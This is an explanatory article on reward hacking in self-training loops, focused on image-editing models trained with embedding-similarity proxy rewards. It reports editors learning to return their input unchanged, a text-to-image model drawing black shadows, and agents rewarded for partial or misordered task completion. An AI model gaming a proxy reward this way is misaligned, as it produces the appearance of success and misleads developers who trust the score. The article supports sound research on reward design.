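# Reward hacking in self-training loops with proxy reward signals

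## How a model is trained on its own outputs

In a self-training loop, a generative model, such as a language model or an image editor, produces outputs, a program scores or filters them, and developers train the model on the result, once or repeatedly. No one has to write the correct answers beforehand, but someone has to supply the score. This is hard because a computer can seldom measure the true objective, which is what the designers actually want, such as a sound argument or a photograph edited as the user asked. Researchers estimate the true objective with human raters, known answers or a stronger independent judge. For training, they usually substitute a proxy reward, a score that a program can compute for every output. Where the proxy reward differs from the true objective, the model can learn to produce outputs that score well but fail at the task, which is called reward hacking.

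The modern loop comes from work on language models. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning for questions with known answers, kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, trained the model further on it (fine-tuning), and repeated the process. On a test of commonsense questions, the trained model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a model thirty times larger. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the model's own grades instead of known answers to select training data. Their 70-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each prompt, graded every answer three times on a scale up to five, and trained on pairs of its best-graded and worst-graded answers. They wanted to avoid the limits of human preference data and of reward models (networks that predict human ratings) that learn from such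 data and then stay frozen.

Image-editing models are trained on their own outputs largely to reduce cost. An editing model normally learns from pairs of source and edited images, and *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) reports that good pairs are much scarcer than ordinary images. *VIBE* (2026) reports that edits made by professional artists give much better data but are expensive and hard to scale. Producing pairs automatically is cheaper. The *Pico-Banana-400K* (2025) dataset cost about $100,000, and *ScaleEdit-12M* (2026) cost about $250,000, where commercial services would have cost over $1 million. Going by the sizes in their names, that is roughly 25 cents and 2 cents a pair, so cost is a much stronger reason to avoid human-made pairs than synthetic ones.

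External judges cost money too. In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) ruled out large proprietary models as too expensive to query throughout reinforcement learning. A 72-billion-parameter open model did worse than chance at judging which of two edits better preserved the parts of the image that should not change. The researchers had pairs of experts discuss and rank outputs in sets of five to build a benchmark for such judges.

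### An edit and its two demands

Instruction-based image editing illustrates the gap between a proxy reward and the true objective. In this task, a model takes a source image and a written instruction and returns an edited image. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen basic operations, from adding an object to removing haze. One is extraction, which isolates a subject on a clean background while keeping its identity.

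Every image edit has to make the requested change (execution) and keep the content that the instruction did not ask to change (preservation). *Trust Your Critic* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores how well an edit does each from 1 to 5, and calls preservation "consistency". The two demands are in some tension, since any real change to a picture can also alter the rest of it.

In *Rubric-CEPR*, Thawkar, Patle and colleagues (2026) give an example of an editor failing the first demand. The source image shows a player in a red shirt, and the instruction is to isolate the red shirt. A correct result shows the complete shirt, unchanged, on a clean background, without the player or the scene. Qwen-Image-Edit, the editor they set out to improve, returned a realistic photograph of the player still wearing the shirt. A viewer can detect the fault only by comparing the photograph with the instruction.

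If such a photograph is identical or nearly identical to the input, it is a no-op edit. A wrong edit makes a change other than the requested one, such as turning the shirt blue or removing the background but keeping the player. A corrupted edit is damaged or has lost content it should have kept. For example, the shirt may be isolated but smeared or missing a sleeve.

### One round of the loop

A round starts with a task. In the loop used by Thawkar and colleagues, a model called the Planner takes an unlabelled photograph and writes an instruction and a machine-readable specification. For the red shirt, the specification requires a complete shirt, forbids the person and the surrounding scene, and lists the shirt's appearance as something to preserve. Nobody supplies the finished picture. Many language-model loops take their prompts from an existing collection instead of writing new ones.

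The editor then generates several candidates for the same instruction, four in the main experiment. Because generation is random, the candidates differ, and an editor that usually fails may succeed once. If each attempt independently has probability p of being valid, the probability of at least one valid candidate among K is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. An editor that isolates the shirt one time in five will therefore produce at least one usable picture in about 59% of four-candidate batches. If p is zero, the probability is zero for any K. Thawkar and colleagues acknowledge that the loop can amplify an occasional success, but that more sampling cannot recover an edit the model never makes.

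Next, a scoring program called the Critic checks each candidate. The loop keeps the best candidate that passes and discards the others. If none passes, that instruction contributes no training target. The developers then fine-tune the editor to produce the chosen picture from the source image and the instruction, training a small set of added weights and leaving the original network unchanged. The updated editor replaces the old one, and the process can repeat, though the main result comes from a single round.

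The loop trains the model on the selected picture as the correct answer. If the photograph of the player scores higher than a clean cut-out of the shirt, the photograph becomes the target for "isolate the red shirt", and training makes similar photographs more likely. A careless human annotator can also put a bad target into a dataset, but a scoring program repeats its mistake wherever the same conditions recur, which gives the model a pattern to learn.

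### What the score measures

Many automatic scores rely on embeddings. An encoder is a network that turns an image or a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its training has arranged matters so that related items tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. The vector is the item's embedding. Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two of them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

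The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only direction matters. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Some encoders, most famously CLIP, place images and texts in the same space, so a program can compare an edited image with the source image or with a sentence describing the result.

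According to Zang and colleagues, builders of editing datasets use text–image similarity to check that an edit matches its instruction and image–image similarity to check that the rest of the picture is unchanged. *Draw-In-Mind* (2025) kept pairs from one existing collection only if the source and edited images had a similarity above 0.9 under CLIP, above 0.9 under a second encoder, DINOv2, and above 0.8 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. It also removed every instruction containing the word "rainbow", because many pairs that passed all the thresholds were poor rainbow edits. This was a one-off cleaning of other models' edits, not a self-training loop, but it shows that bad edits can pass a similarity filter and remain in the data until someone looks at the images and writes a rule to remove them.

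In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and treated the most common final answer as correct. Each answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. Agreement thus served as a proxy for correctness, the true objective. The two tend to go together when the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

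A program that checks outputs in this way is called a verifier. Verifiers are most reliable when they have a known answer to check against. In the counting task from *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), the answer to every problem is a single whole number, and the verifier compares the model's number with it. The red shirt edit has no single correct answer, because many slightly different pictures would satisfy the instruction, so a verifier for edits has to estimate success from the features it can measure.

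Designers can combine the results of several checks into a scalar reward, a single number in which a high score for preservation may offset a low one for execution. Or they can use a hard gate, a set of pass/fail checks that excludes any candidate that fails one of them. Thawkar and colleagues apply a gate first, then rank only the candidates that pass. A gate can make a false accept, accepting an invalid output such as the photograph of the player, or a false reject, rejecting a valid one such as a clean picture of the shirt.

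### Two kinds of update

Once the outputs have scores, developers can train the model on them using filtered fine-tuning or online reinforcement learning. The same faulty score causes different problems depending on the method.

Filtered fine-tuning is ordinary supervised training on selected outputs. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, set out a common version: sample several responses to each prompt, retain only those with the highest reward, and adjust the model to maximise

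Σ log π(a | x)

over the retained set, where π(a | x) is the probability that the model gives response a to prompt x. In this version the score decides which outputs enter the training set and then drops out of the calculation. (Thawkar and colleagues also give each accepted target a weight.) Loops differ in where the next round of training starts. Zelikman and colleagues went back to the original model each time and trained it afresh on the newest data, whereas the version that Xiong and colleagues describe continues from the current one.

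In online reinforcement learning the model keeps generating new outputs as it trains, and the score enters the update itself. The basic method, policy gradient, works out which change to the model's weights would make an output more probable and multiplies that change by the output's reward. GRPO, a widely used variant, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and replaces each reward rᵢ with a relative score, the advantage:

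Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6, so the update raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the rest. Filtered fine-tuning would train only on the successful response. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model.

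When scores are continuous, dividing by the standard deviation can turn small differences in reward into large differences in advantage. Rewards of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. If a photograph of the player scores one hundredth of a point higher than the alternatives, that can push the model towards it as hard as a much larger difference would.

Image editors need a different formula, because many of them generate a picture by removing noise in stages and have no convenient probability to raise or lower. At each stage such a model predicts a direction in which to move the noisy image. Zhao and colleagues train theirs with a method called DiffusionNFT, which converts the score into a number r between 0 and 1 and minimises

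r ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) ‖v⁻ − v‖²

Here v is the direction towards the sampled picture, and v⁺ and v⁻ are two combinations of the old and new models' predictions. The first term pulls the new model towards the picture, and the second pushes it away. A picture with r = 0.9 is therefore mostly an example to follow, while one with r = 0.1 is mostly an example to avoid.

It is unclear how much the choice of update affects performance. Chaudhry compared GRPO with filtered fine-tuning, using the same prompts and verifier, and GRPO solved 77.8% of held-out problems against 66.9% for fine-tuning. In mathematics experiments by Xiong and colleagues, GRPO averaged 56.3% and an improved form of filtered fine-tuning averaged 56.1%. The results probably differ partly because Chaudhry's main comparison drew the fine-tuning data once, from the untrained model, while Xiong and colleagues drew new samples throughout.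 When Chaudhry resampled over three rounds, fine-tuning recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. Chaudhry's experiment also covers only one synthetic task and one base model.

Both comparisons used verifiers with known answers. When a score can misjudge outputs, it matters how the training method treats low-scoring candidates. Suppose one candidate is a clean picture of the red shirt, another is the photograph of the player, and the score wrongly ranks the photograph higher. Filtered fine-tuning trains on the photograph and discards the correct picture. Online reinforcement learning also trains towards the photograph, and if the correct picture scores below the group's average, GRPO makes the editor less likely to produce it again.

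## Why an unchanged output can score well on embedding similarity

An unchanged image starts with an advantage on most embedding scores. It keeps everything the instruction did not ask to change, and it often resembles the description of the finished edit too, because most instructions alter only part of a picture. The size of the advantage depends on the score's formula.

The table lists four common formulas. In them, x is the source image, y is the editor's output, s is a caption for the source, t is a caption for the intended result, and E is the encoder.

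| Score | Formula | Value for a no-op (y = x) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the source | cos(E(y), E(x)) | 1, the maximum |
| Similarity to the target caption | cos(E(y), E(t)) | The source's own score, often close to that of a real edit |
| Directional similarity | cos(E(y) − E(x), E(t) − E(s)) | Undefined, 0 by convention |
| Gain over the source | cos(E(y), E(t)) − cos(E(x), E(t)) | 0 |

### Similarity to the source or to a caption

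Similarity to the source measures preservation. If the output is identical to the source, so is its embedding, and the cosine similarity is 1 whichever encoder is used. No edit can score higher, and an edit that changes the picture will normally score lower. Zang and colleagues point out that a successful object replacement is bound to score badly on preservation measures because it alters so much of the picture. Measures without an encoder also give identical images their best score, which is 1 for SSIM and 0 for a pixel-by-pixel difference.

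An unchanged output can also score well when it is compared with a known correct result. In *Learning Action and Reasoning-Centric Image Editing from Videos and Simulations* (2024), an editor that simply returned the source image beat every existing model in the comparison on pixel distance and on CLIP and DINO similarity to the correct image. A correct edit usually leaves most of the picture unchanged, so the source is already close to the correct image. An editor that attempts the change also risks introducing small errors elsewhere.

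Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ADIEE*, faced this problem when labeling failed edits automatically. They considered it unreliable to fail every output that resembled the correct result less than the untouched input did, because CLIP and DINO respond mainly to high-level content and often miss fine detail. They therefore used these similarities only to catch extreme cases, failing an output when both its CLIP and DINO scores fell within the range of the lowest 5% of scores for untouched inputs.

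An unchanged image can score well on similarity to the target caption, even though that caption describes the finished picture, because the captions before and after an edit tend to share most of their content. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the instruction is to remove the bread from a photograph of a meal. The source caption is "a plate of food with broccoli and bread" and the target caption is "a plate of food with broccoli". The unchanged photograph already matches nearly all of the target caption, so removing the bread can add only a little to the score.

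*Text Guided Image Editing with Automatic Concept Locating and Forgetting* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared four editors on TEdBench, a set of 100 editing tasks, and concluded that two of them, InstructPix2Pix and HIVE, were largely duplicating the input. Both had smaller pixel distances from the source than the other editors, and both had negative values on a measure of whether the output had moved towards the requested content. These two also had the lowest caption similarity, but all four editors scored between 28.11 and 28.94 (similarity multiplied by 100). The evidence of copying is somewhat mixed, because people in the study's user survey rated InstructPix2Pix slightly above one of the other two editors for following the text (3.49 against 3.44).

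Caption similarity can also rank editors in the wrong order. *ByteMorph* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text) to judge how well several editors carried out camera zooms. AnySD got the lowest score, 40.92, and ByteMorpher, the researchers' own editor, got the highest, 84.08. Yet AnySD had higher caption similarity (0.309 against 0.301) and higher image similarity (0.911 against 0.847). These averages are what one would expect from an editor that changes too little, but they do not prove that AnySD returned its inputs unchanged. Directional similarity to the captions put the two editors in the right order, with 0.001 for AnySD and 0.048 for ByteMorpher.

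### Directional similarity

Directional similarity compares the change in the image with the change in the caption. If the captions are "a photo of a horse" and "a photo of a zebra", subtracting the first embedding from the second removes much of what they share and leaves a direction that roughly represents turning a horse into a zebra. The score is high if the image embedding moved in a similar direction. Zang and colleagues call it arguably the most critical metric for instruction-based editing.

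A no-op has no direction, because E(y) − E(x) is a vector of zeros and the formula then divides zero by zero. A program needs a convention for this case, and Chen and colleagues give an unchanged image a score of zero. The no-op no longer gets a perfect score, but the scale runs down to −1, so a genuine attempt at the edit will still rank below a no-op if its embedding moves slightly the wrong way.

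A more serious weakness is that the score does not depend on how much the image changed. As the definition in *FlowSlider* (2026) makes explicit, the formula divides by the lengths of both change vectors. For any positive number c,

cos(c · Δimage, Δtext) = cos(Δimage, Δtext)

so a change one-hundredth the size, in the same direction, earns the same score. If the instruction is to turn a red shirt blue, a shirt with a barely visible blue tint can in principle score as well as a blue one. *FlowSlider* applies the measure to edits made at a range of strengths, where this matters a good deal: the score can show whether an edit went in the right direction, but a separate measure has to show how far it went.

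Dividing by length also magnifies noise. Image editors rarely return exactly the same pixels, because converting a picture to and from the model's internal format alters it slightly. The resulting change in the embedding may be tiny, but its direction counts as much in the formula as that of a real edit. The CLIP model used in *FlowSlider* has 768-dimensional embeddings. If the noise pointed in a uniformly random direction, its cosine with the caption change would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. The highest cosine among four such outputs would average about 0.037. This estimate is rough because real noise is not uniform, but it is not far below the 0.048 that ByteMorpher averaged on camera zooms. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidate could therefore select a near-copy because of its noise.

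*EditCLIP* (2025) raises a different objection, that directional scores ignore whether an edit preserves the structure of the source. Adding a score for similarity to the source would help with this, but it would also strengthen the incentive to make faint changes, which can earn the maximum directional score while losing almost nothing on preservation.

Directional scores are still worth using because they take little compute and do not depend on a vision-language model's judgement. *SIA* (2026) reports them alongside model-based judgements for this reason. It also notes that the usual version penalises correct outputs when an editor sees a demonstration of several changes but has to copy only some of them, because a correct output should not move in the full direction of the demonstration. *SIA* adds a version that uses captions of the changes the editor should keep.

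### Gain over the source

Subtracting the source's score is a direct way to remove credit for what was already in the picture. Thawkar and colleagues do this with features from the vision-language model inside the editor. They first rescale the cosine between an image and a prompt p so that it lies between 0 and 1, and call the result support:

a(image, p) = ½ [1 + cos(image features, prompt features)]

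The gain is a(y, p) − a(x, p). For a no-op it is exactly zero, whatever the prompt.

A gain of zero need not produce a reward of zero, though. The full reward combines its terms with geometric means, which multiply the terms together and take a root. A term of exactly zero would make the whole reward zero. But Thawkar and colleagues describe the terms that enter the rubric's means as "shifted-sigmoid supports". A sigmoid is an S-shaped function that converts any number into one strictly between 0 and 1:

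σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose a program converts a gain d into a score σ(k(d − m)), where k sets the steepness of the curve and m shifts it sideways. A no-op has zero gain, so its score is σ(−km), which is 0.5 with no shift and about 0.12 with k = 20 and m = 0.1. Thawkar and colleagues do not give their steepness or shift, so a no-op's score at this step is unknown, but it cannot be zero.

Such a curve is sensible because embeddings are noisy, and a correct edit may show a small or even negative gain on one prompt. If such readings set the reward to zero, the loop would discard many good edits. But the curve also gives an unchanged output some credit for execution, on top of which it can get a perfect score for preservation.

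### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the instruction is to isolate the red shirt, and the editor produces three candidates: the untouched photograph of the player, the photograph with a very slightly paler background, and a clean picture of the shirt on white. The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Score | Untouched photograph | Slightly paler background | Clean picture of the shirt |
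|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the source | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Similarity to the target caption | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.300 |
| Directional similarity | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gain in support | 0 | 0.001 | 0.030 |

The clean picture has the highest caption similarity and the largest gain, as it should. But a reward that averages source similarity and caption similarity gives the untouched photograph 0.62 and the clean picture 0.50. The clean picture is 0.06 ahead on caption similarity and 0.30 behind on source similarity, so it scores higher overall only if caption similarity gets more than five-sixths of the total weight.

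Averaging source similarity with directional similarity changes the top-scoring candidate to the photograph with the paler background, which scores about 0.60. The untouched photograph scores 0.50 and the clean picture 0.45. Training on the top-scoring candidate would teach the editor to make faint changes.

A reward that multiplies execution by preservation can fail too. Let execution be σ(20d), preservation be similarity to the source, and the reward be the square root of their product. The untouched photograph scores √(0.5 × 1), or 0.71, and the clean picture scores √(0.646 × 0.70), or 0.67. If the designers use σ(20(d − 0.1)) instead, the scores become 0.35 and 0.37, and the clean picture wins. The images and the encoder stay the same, so a constant in the formula determines which picture becomes the training target.

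### Measurements on real edits

Thawkar and colleagues tested how their reward ranks edits on a fixed set of 210 pairs, each containing a stronger and a weaker edit for the same instruction. The set has 30 pairs for each of seven kinds of edit: action changes, colour changes, material changes, additions, removals, replacements, and compositions that combine edits. They also used the set to compare valid edits with three kinds of deliberately invalid output: unchanged outputs (no-ops), corrupted edits and wrong edits.

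They report the comparison with invalid outputs as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen valid edit scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. These AUCs are for the score without the gate, which rejected every no-op on the probe.

| Version of the reward | Valid edits against no-ops | Against corrupted edits | Against wrong edits |
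|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.461 | 0.916 | 0.957 |
| Without the rubric checks | 0.317 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Without the object detector | 0.503 | 0.967 | 0.991 |
| With a relaxed preservation gate | 0.495 | 0.910 | 0.955 |

The full reward separates valid edits from corrupted and wrong ones well, but on average it scores no-ops slightly higher than valid edits. None of the seven versions that Thawkar and colleagues tested scored above 0.503 against no-ops, which is about chance.

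The version of the reward without the rubric checks is the most informative about embeddings. The rubric checks put yes/no questions to the editor's vision-language model and use an object detector for additions. Without them, the reward only compares the gain for the requested edit with the gain for incorrect alternative instructions, and measures preservation. This version is almost perfect against corrupted and wrong edits but much worse than guessing against no-ops.

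The formulas suggest that an unchanged output can score well because it gets the highest possible score for preservation and gains no support for either the requested edit or the alternatives, so the comparison between them stays even. A corrupted edit loses points for preservation, and a wrong edit loses the comparison because it gains support for an instruction that nobody gave. Thawkar and colleagues do not test this explanation directly.

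The paper gives no margin of error for the 0.461 figure. If each class contained about 100 images, which would fit the reported percentages, the standard error would be roughly 0.04. In that case 0.461 would be compatible with guessing, though 0.317 would still be clearly below chance. An AUC also compares edits across the whole probe, so it is not exactly the probability that a no-op would beat a valid edit of the same photograph. Even so, 0.461 is a poor result for a score meant for choosing training targets.

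The absolute scores don't help much either. Thawkar and colleagues found that a scalar reward still gave the invalid outputs between 0.39 and 0.60. Their method requires an overall reward of at least 0.30. If these scores and that minimum are on the same scale, the minimum alone would not exclude outputs with such scores.

### How preservation comes to dominate

Simply multiplying all the reward's components together picked the stronger edit in only 36.7% of the 210 pairs, which is worse than chance. It was right for 13% of action changes, 17% of colour changes and 20% of compositions. Thawkar and colleagues attribute this to too much weight on preservation, which penalises large but legitimate changes.

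When a score multiplies its components, a component that varies widely affects the ranking more than one that hardly changes. In the invented example, replacing the untouched photograph with the clean picture multiplies similarity to the source by 0.70, but multiplies support for the target caption by only about 1.05, from 0.62 to 0.65. The product therefore falls from 0.62 to 0.46, even though the clean picture is the correct answer.

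Rebalancing the terms made a large difference. The reward that Thawkar and colleagues use to select targets scored the stronger edit higher in 84.8% of pairs, though this figure also reflects the applicable feasibility checks. The part of the reward that measures only the edit reached 84% by itself, which suggests that most of the improvement came from reducing the influence of preservation. Accuracy still varied by type of edit. The final reward was correct for 97% of replacements and 60% of removals, compared with 87% and 60% for the plain product.

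These results show that a score can be good at choosing between two attempted edits but poor at telling an attempted edit from no edit. A designer who tested only pairs of real attempts would miss the problem. However, the probe does not include object isolation, which is the task in the red shirt example and the main target of the training. Thawkar and colleagues also used automatic judges for their evaluation, and they acknowledge that independent human assessment would strengthen their claims.

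### Choosing among adjustment edits

Embedding scores can also select poor edits when none of the candidates is a no-op. Thawkar and colleagues examined this for adjustment edits, which alter an attribute of something in the picture, such as its colour. They took 12 examples, generated six candidates for each, and let different signals choose one. They then measured how much of the possible improvement each signal obtained:

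capture = (quality of the chosen candidate − average quality) / (quality of the best candidate − average quality)

Always choosing the best candidate gives a capture of 1, and choosing at random gives 0 on average. In this test, the best candidate scored 0.52 points higher than the average one on an editing benchmark's five-point scale.

Selecting candidates by asking a vision-language model whether the edit had succeeded captured 0.30 of the improvement. Selecting them by an embedding margin captured −0.34, and using the same margin computed only on the changed part of the image captured −0.50. The candidates selected by these two margins were 0.18 and 0.26 points worse than the average, respectively.

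Twelve examples are too few for a precise estimate, and the test concerns visual quality more than outright failure. Thawkar and colleagues suggest that several of the candidates satisfied the instruction and that the signals did not reliably identify the best-looking one. Even so, a loop would have done better choosing adjustment edits at random than by these margins.

Internal scores are more useful when an instruction's result is easy to check. With Step1X-Edit, a second editor, the candidates the Critic chose captured 61% of the possible improvement on object removal and 30% on object isolation. The Critic's score correlated with quality at 0.64 for removal and 0.16 for isolation.

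### The same errors in agent training

Researchers had already found similar false positives when they used cosine similarity to train agents, which are programs that take a series of actions in an environment. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied rewards that compare an embedding of the agent's behaviour with an embedding of a written instruction. They tested these rewards in three game-like environments: Crafter, Minigrid and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

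One problem was that agents could get credit for completing only part of an instruction. If the instruction is to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, an agent that only picks up the tool can receive a high score because its behaviour is similar to what was asked. This resembles an image edit that makes only part of the requested change. Another problem was that the score was insensitive to order. An agent that should turn off a machine before maintaining it may score well for doing the maintenance first, because the behaviour contains the same actions.

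To test for these errors, Huang and colleagues altered correctly matched pairs of behaviours and instructions so that the behaviour no longer satisfied the instruction. They reversed the behaviour, negated the instruction, swapped the order of two tasks, or removed one of the tasks, but the similarity scores remained high.

In Montezuma's Revenge, where the goal was to fetch a key and leave the room, agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs. In Crafter, agents trained with two different similarity rewards scored 9.4 and 10.8, while an agent without any extra reward scored 16.8. Agents with similarity rewards also did worse in Minigrid, but the differences in Montezuma's Revenge were very small. Huang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of error by adding undeserved rewards in one experiment and removing deserved ones in another, and found that the undeserved rewards did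 more damage.

They acknowledge that their tasks may exaggerate the effect, since the agents had to complete long sequences of actions for very rare rewards. An image edit is a single output, so the damage may well differ in size. As a remedy, they replaced the continuous score with a single reward of 1, given only when similarity passed a high threshold. This raised one agent's Minigrid score from 12.4 to 31.2, but it made almost no difference in Montezuma's Revenge (0.142 before and 0.137 after).

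## Editors that learned to return their input, and why this is reward hacking

Thawkar and colleagues ranked a fixed set of images, so their probe showed which images a score would select but not what an editor would learn from it. In 2026, three research groups reported training runs that address the second question. Each group started with an editor that already followed most instructions, rewarded it partly for keeping its output similar to the source, and got an editor that returned its input almost unchanged.

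### Equal weights for preservation and execution

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 on two scores from a judge model they had built, one for preservation and one for execution. They rescaled both scores to lie between 0 and 1, and their first reward was the plain average:

R = 0.5 × preservation + 0.5 × execution

If the lowest mark becomes 0, an unchanged image scores 1 for preservation and 0 for execution, so its reward is 0.5. A real edit gets a higher reward only if its two scores add up to more than 1. For example, if two edits both score 0.75 for preservation, one that scores 0.5 for execution gets 0.625, which is more than the copy gets, while a failed attempt that scores 0 for execution gets 0.375, which is less.

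The editor learned to return images nearly identical to its input. The table gives its scores on two public benchmarks, GEdit-Bench (out of 10) and ImgEdit (out of 5), alongside those of the original editor and of editors trained with two later versions of the reward.

| Reward used in training | Instruction following (GEdit) | Image quality (GEdit) | Overall (GEdit) | Overall (ImgEdit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
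| None (original editor) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| 0.5 × preservation + 0.5 × execution | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| 0.4 × preservation + 0.6 × execution | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| Execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × preservation) | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

The copying editor has the best image quality in the table, which makes sense because an unedited photograph contains no editing mistakes. A developer who watched only image quality would therefore have thought the training was going well.

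Zhao and colleagues first tried raising the weight on execution to 0.6. They describe the improvement as slight, though the overall score recovered from 1.06 to 6.51. The editor was still worse than before training. The new weights weaken the incentive to copy but don't remove it. A copy now earns 0.4 instead of 0.5, and an edit with a preservation score of 0.7 needs an execution score above 0.20 to beat it, down from 0.30.

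The reward that worked multiplies execution by a factor that depends on preservation. A copy scores zero on execution, so it earns nothing, however well it preserves the source. Preservation still counts, but only in proportion to how much of the edit was made. For an edit that scores 0.5 on execution and 0.8 on preservation, raising execution by 0.1 adds 0.092 to the reward, while raising preservation by 0.1 adds only 0.02. Under equal weights, each would have added 0.05. This was also the only reward in the comparison that rose consistently during training.

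The new formula has the opposite weakness. A complete edit that ruins the rest of the picture earns 0.6, while a half-finished edit that preserves everything else earns 0.5. Zhao and colleagues report no sign that their editor exploited this.

The arithmetic explains why a copy can beat a failed edit, but it doesn't fully explain the collapse. The original editor scored 8.15 out of 10 for following instructions, so most of its edits should have earned well over 0.5. Zhao and colleagues attribute the collapse to preservation being much easier to improve than execution. Their training compared 16 candidates for each instruction. If all 16 make the requested change about equally well, the candidates that alter the picture least get the highest rewards, and edits can become fainter with each update. If all 16 fail, an unchanged image would rank first. Both processes favour copying, but the published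 results do not show which mattered more, or why training did not reverse once the edits began to disappear.

A model can still hack a reward that has no preservation term. When Zhao and colleagues trained a text-to-image model only on how well it followed the prompt, it responded to short prompts that just named an object by drawing a black shadow of that object, which matched the words but was useless as a picture. They fixed this in the same way, by multiplying the prompt-following score by a factor that depends on image quality.

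### Copies of product photographs

An advertiser may want to edit a photo of a bottle to put it on a bathroom shelf without altering its label. Khanna, Yadav and Singh (2026), in *ProductConsistency*, trained Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 for such edits. They fine-tuned it on example edits, then used reinforcement learning and compared several rewards.

One reward used a detector and a segmentation model to cut the product out of the source and edited images, then measured the similarity between the two cut-outs' embeddings from an encoder called SigLIP-2. It sensibly left out the background, which the editor was supposed to change. An edit that kept the bottle intact and put a new bathroom behind it could in principle have earned the maximum reward. But redrawing the scene risked small changes to the bottle, and the new background earned nothing, so the editor learned to reproduce the input.

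The table compares this editor with the model before reinforcement learning and with a model trained on the caption-based reward that Khanna and colleagues finally chose. GPT-5.1 gave the marks out of 10 in the last four rows.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Similarity of the product region | Caption-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the product's text (lower is better) | 0.780 | 0.207 | 0.208 |
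| CLIP similarity of the product | 0.879 | 0.954 | 0.925 |
| DINO similarity of the product | 0.695 | 0.880 | 0.799 |
| Product consistency | 8.28 | 9.09 | 8.89 |
| Accuracy and style of text | 7.59 | 9.21 | 8.89 |
| Aesthetics and instruction following | 8.16 | 5.39 | 8.34 |
| Average of the three marks | 8.01 | 7.90 | 8.71 |

The copying editor came first on five of the six separate measures. An exact copy gets full marks from any encoder, so CLIP and DINO don't provide an independent check, even though they are different encoders from SigLIP-2. An exact copy also has no spelling mistakes in its label. Even GPT-5.1, a separate and much more capable judge, gave the copies high marks when asked whether the product had stayed the same, because it had. A measure has to test whether the requested change took place to expose this exploit. Only one did, and averaging it with the other two reduced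 a fall of 2.77 points to 0.11.

The caption-based reward compares captions instead of images. A vision-language model captions the product in the edited image, and the reward is the embedding similarity between this caption and the one the researchers used to generate the original product image. A second reward measures errors in the product's text. Captions leave out most fine visual detail, so a good edit can score about as well as a copy.

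This removes most of the advantage of copying but does not penalise it. The caption of an unchanged image still describes the right product, and its text is still correct. Khanna and colleagues trained until the reward on held-out images converged and did not find copying, so the remaining incentive was apparently too weak to cause it in their setting. There is little evidence that the caption reward works better than other judges. A model trained on EditReward, a general-purpose judge of edits, averaged 8.68, while one trained on the caption reward averaged 8.71.

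### Judges that overlook damage

The third editor that learned to return its input comes from an attempt by Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) to fix the opposite problem. In *CoCoEdit*, they found that editors trained only on a vision-language model's judgement followed instructions better but damaged more of the surrounding picture.

To measure the damage, they marked the region each instruction should affect and calculated the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) outside it. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of pixel error:

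PSNR = 10 log₁₀(maximum pixel value² / mean squared error)

Edit-R1 trains image editors using a vision-language model as the only judge. On GEdit-Bench, it raised the editing score of FLUX.1 Kontext from 6.29 to 7.11 and lowered its PSNR, which is higher when the output matches the source more closely. The drop of 5.15 decibels means about 3.3 times the squared error. For Qwen-Image-Edit, the editing score rose from 7.56 to 7.75 and PSNR fell by 1.04 decibels.

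Wu and colleagues also asked people to rank the outputs of each editor's versions on 100 randomly selected examples. People ranked the Edit-R1 version below the original for both editors on both benchmarks. For FLUX.1 Kontext on GEdit-Bench, the average rank worsened from 2.1 to 2.6, where 1 is best.

Wu and colleagues therefore added a second reward for pixel similarity outside the marked region. With equal weights on the judge's score and similarity, PSNR rose rapidly, the editing score fell sharply, and the editor eventually produced outputs with no visible edit. They attribute this to pixel similarity deciding most of the comparisons between candidates, because it changed with every difference, while the judge often gave the same score to candidates that differed slightly.

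Like the product reward, this one excluded the part of the picture that was supposed to change, and the editor still learned to copy its input. Restricting a similarity score to the region that should stay the same stops it from penalising the requested change, but does not reward the editor for making that change.

Moving the weights to 0.8 for the judge and 0.2 for similarity made training more stable. Wu and colleagues then added two penalties to the training objective. If d is the distance between the edited image and the source, measured in the model's internal format, the penalties are

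max(0, d outside the region − τ⁺) for high-scoring candidates

max(0, τ⁻ − d inside the region) for low-scoring candidates

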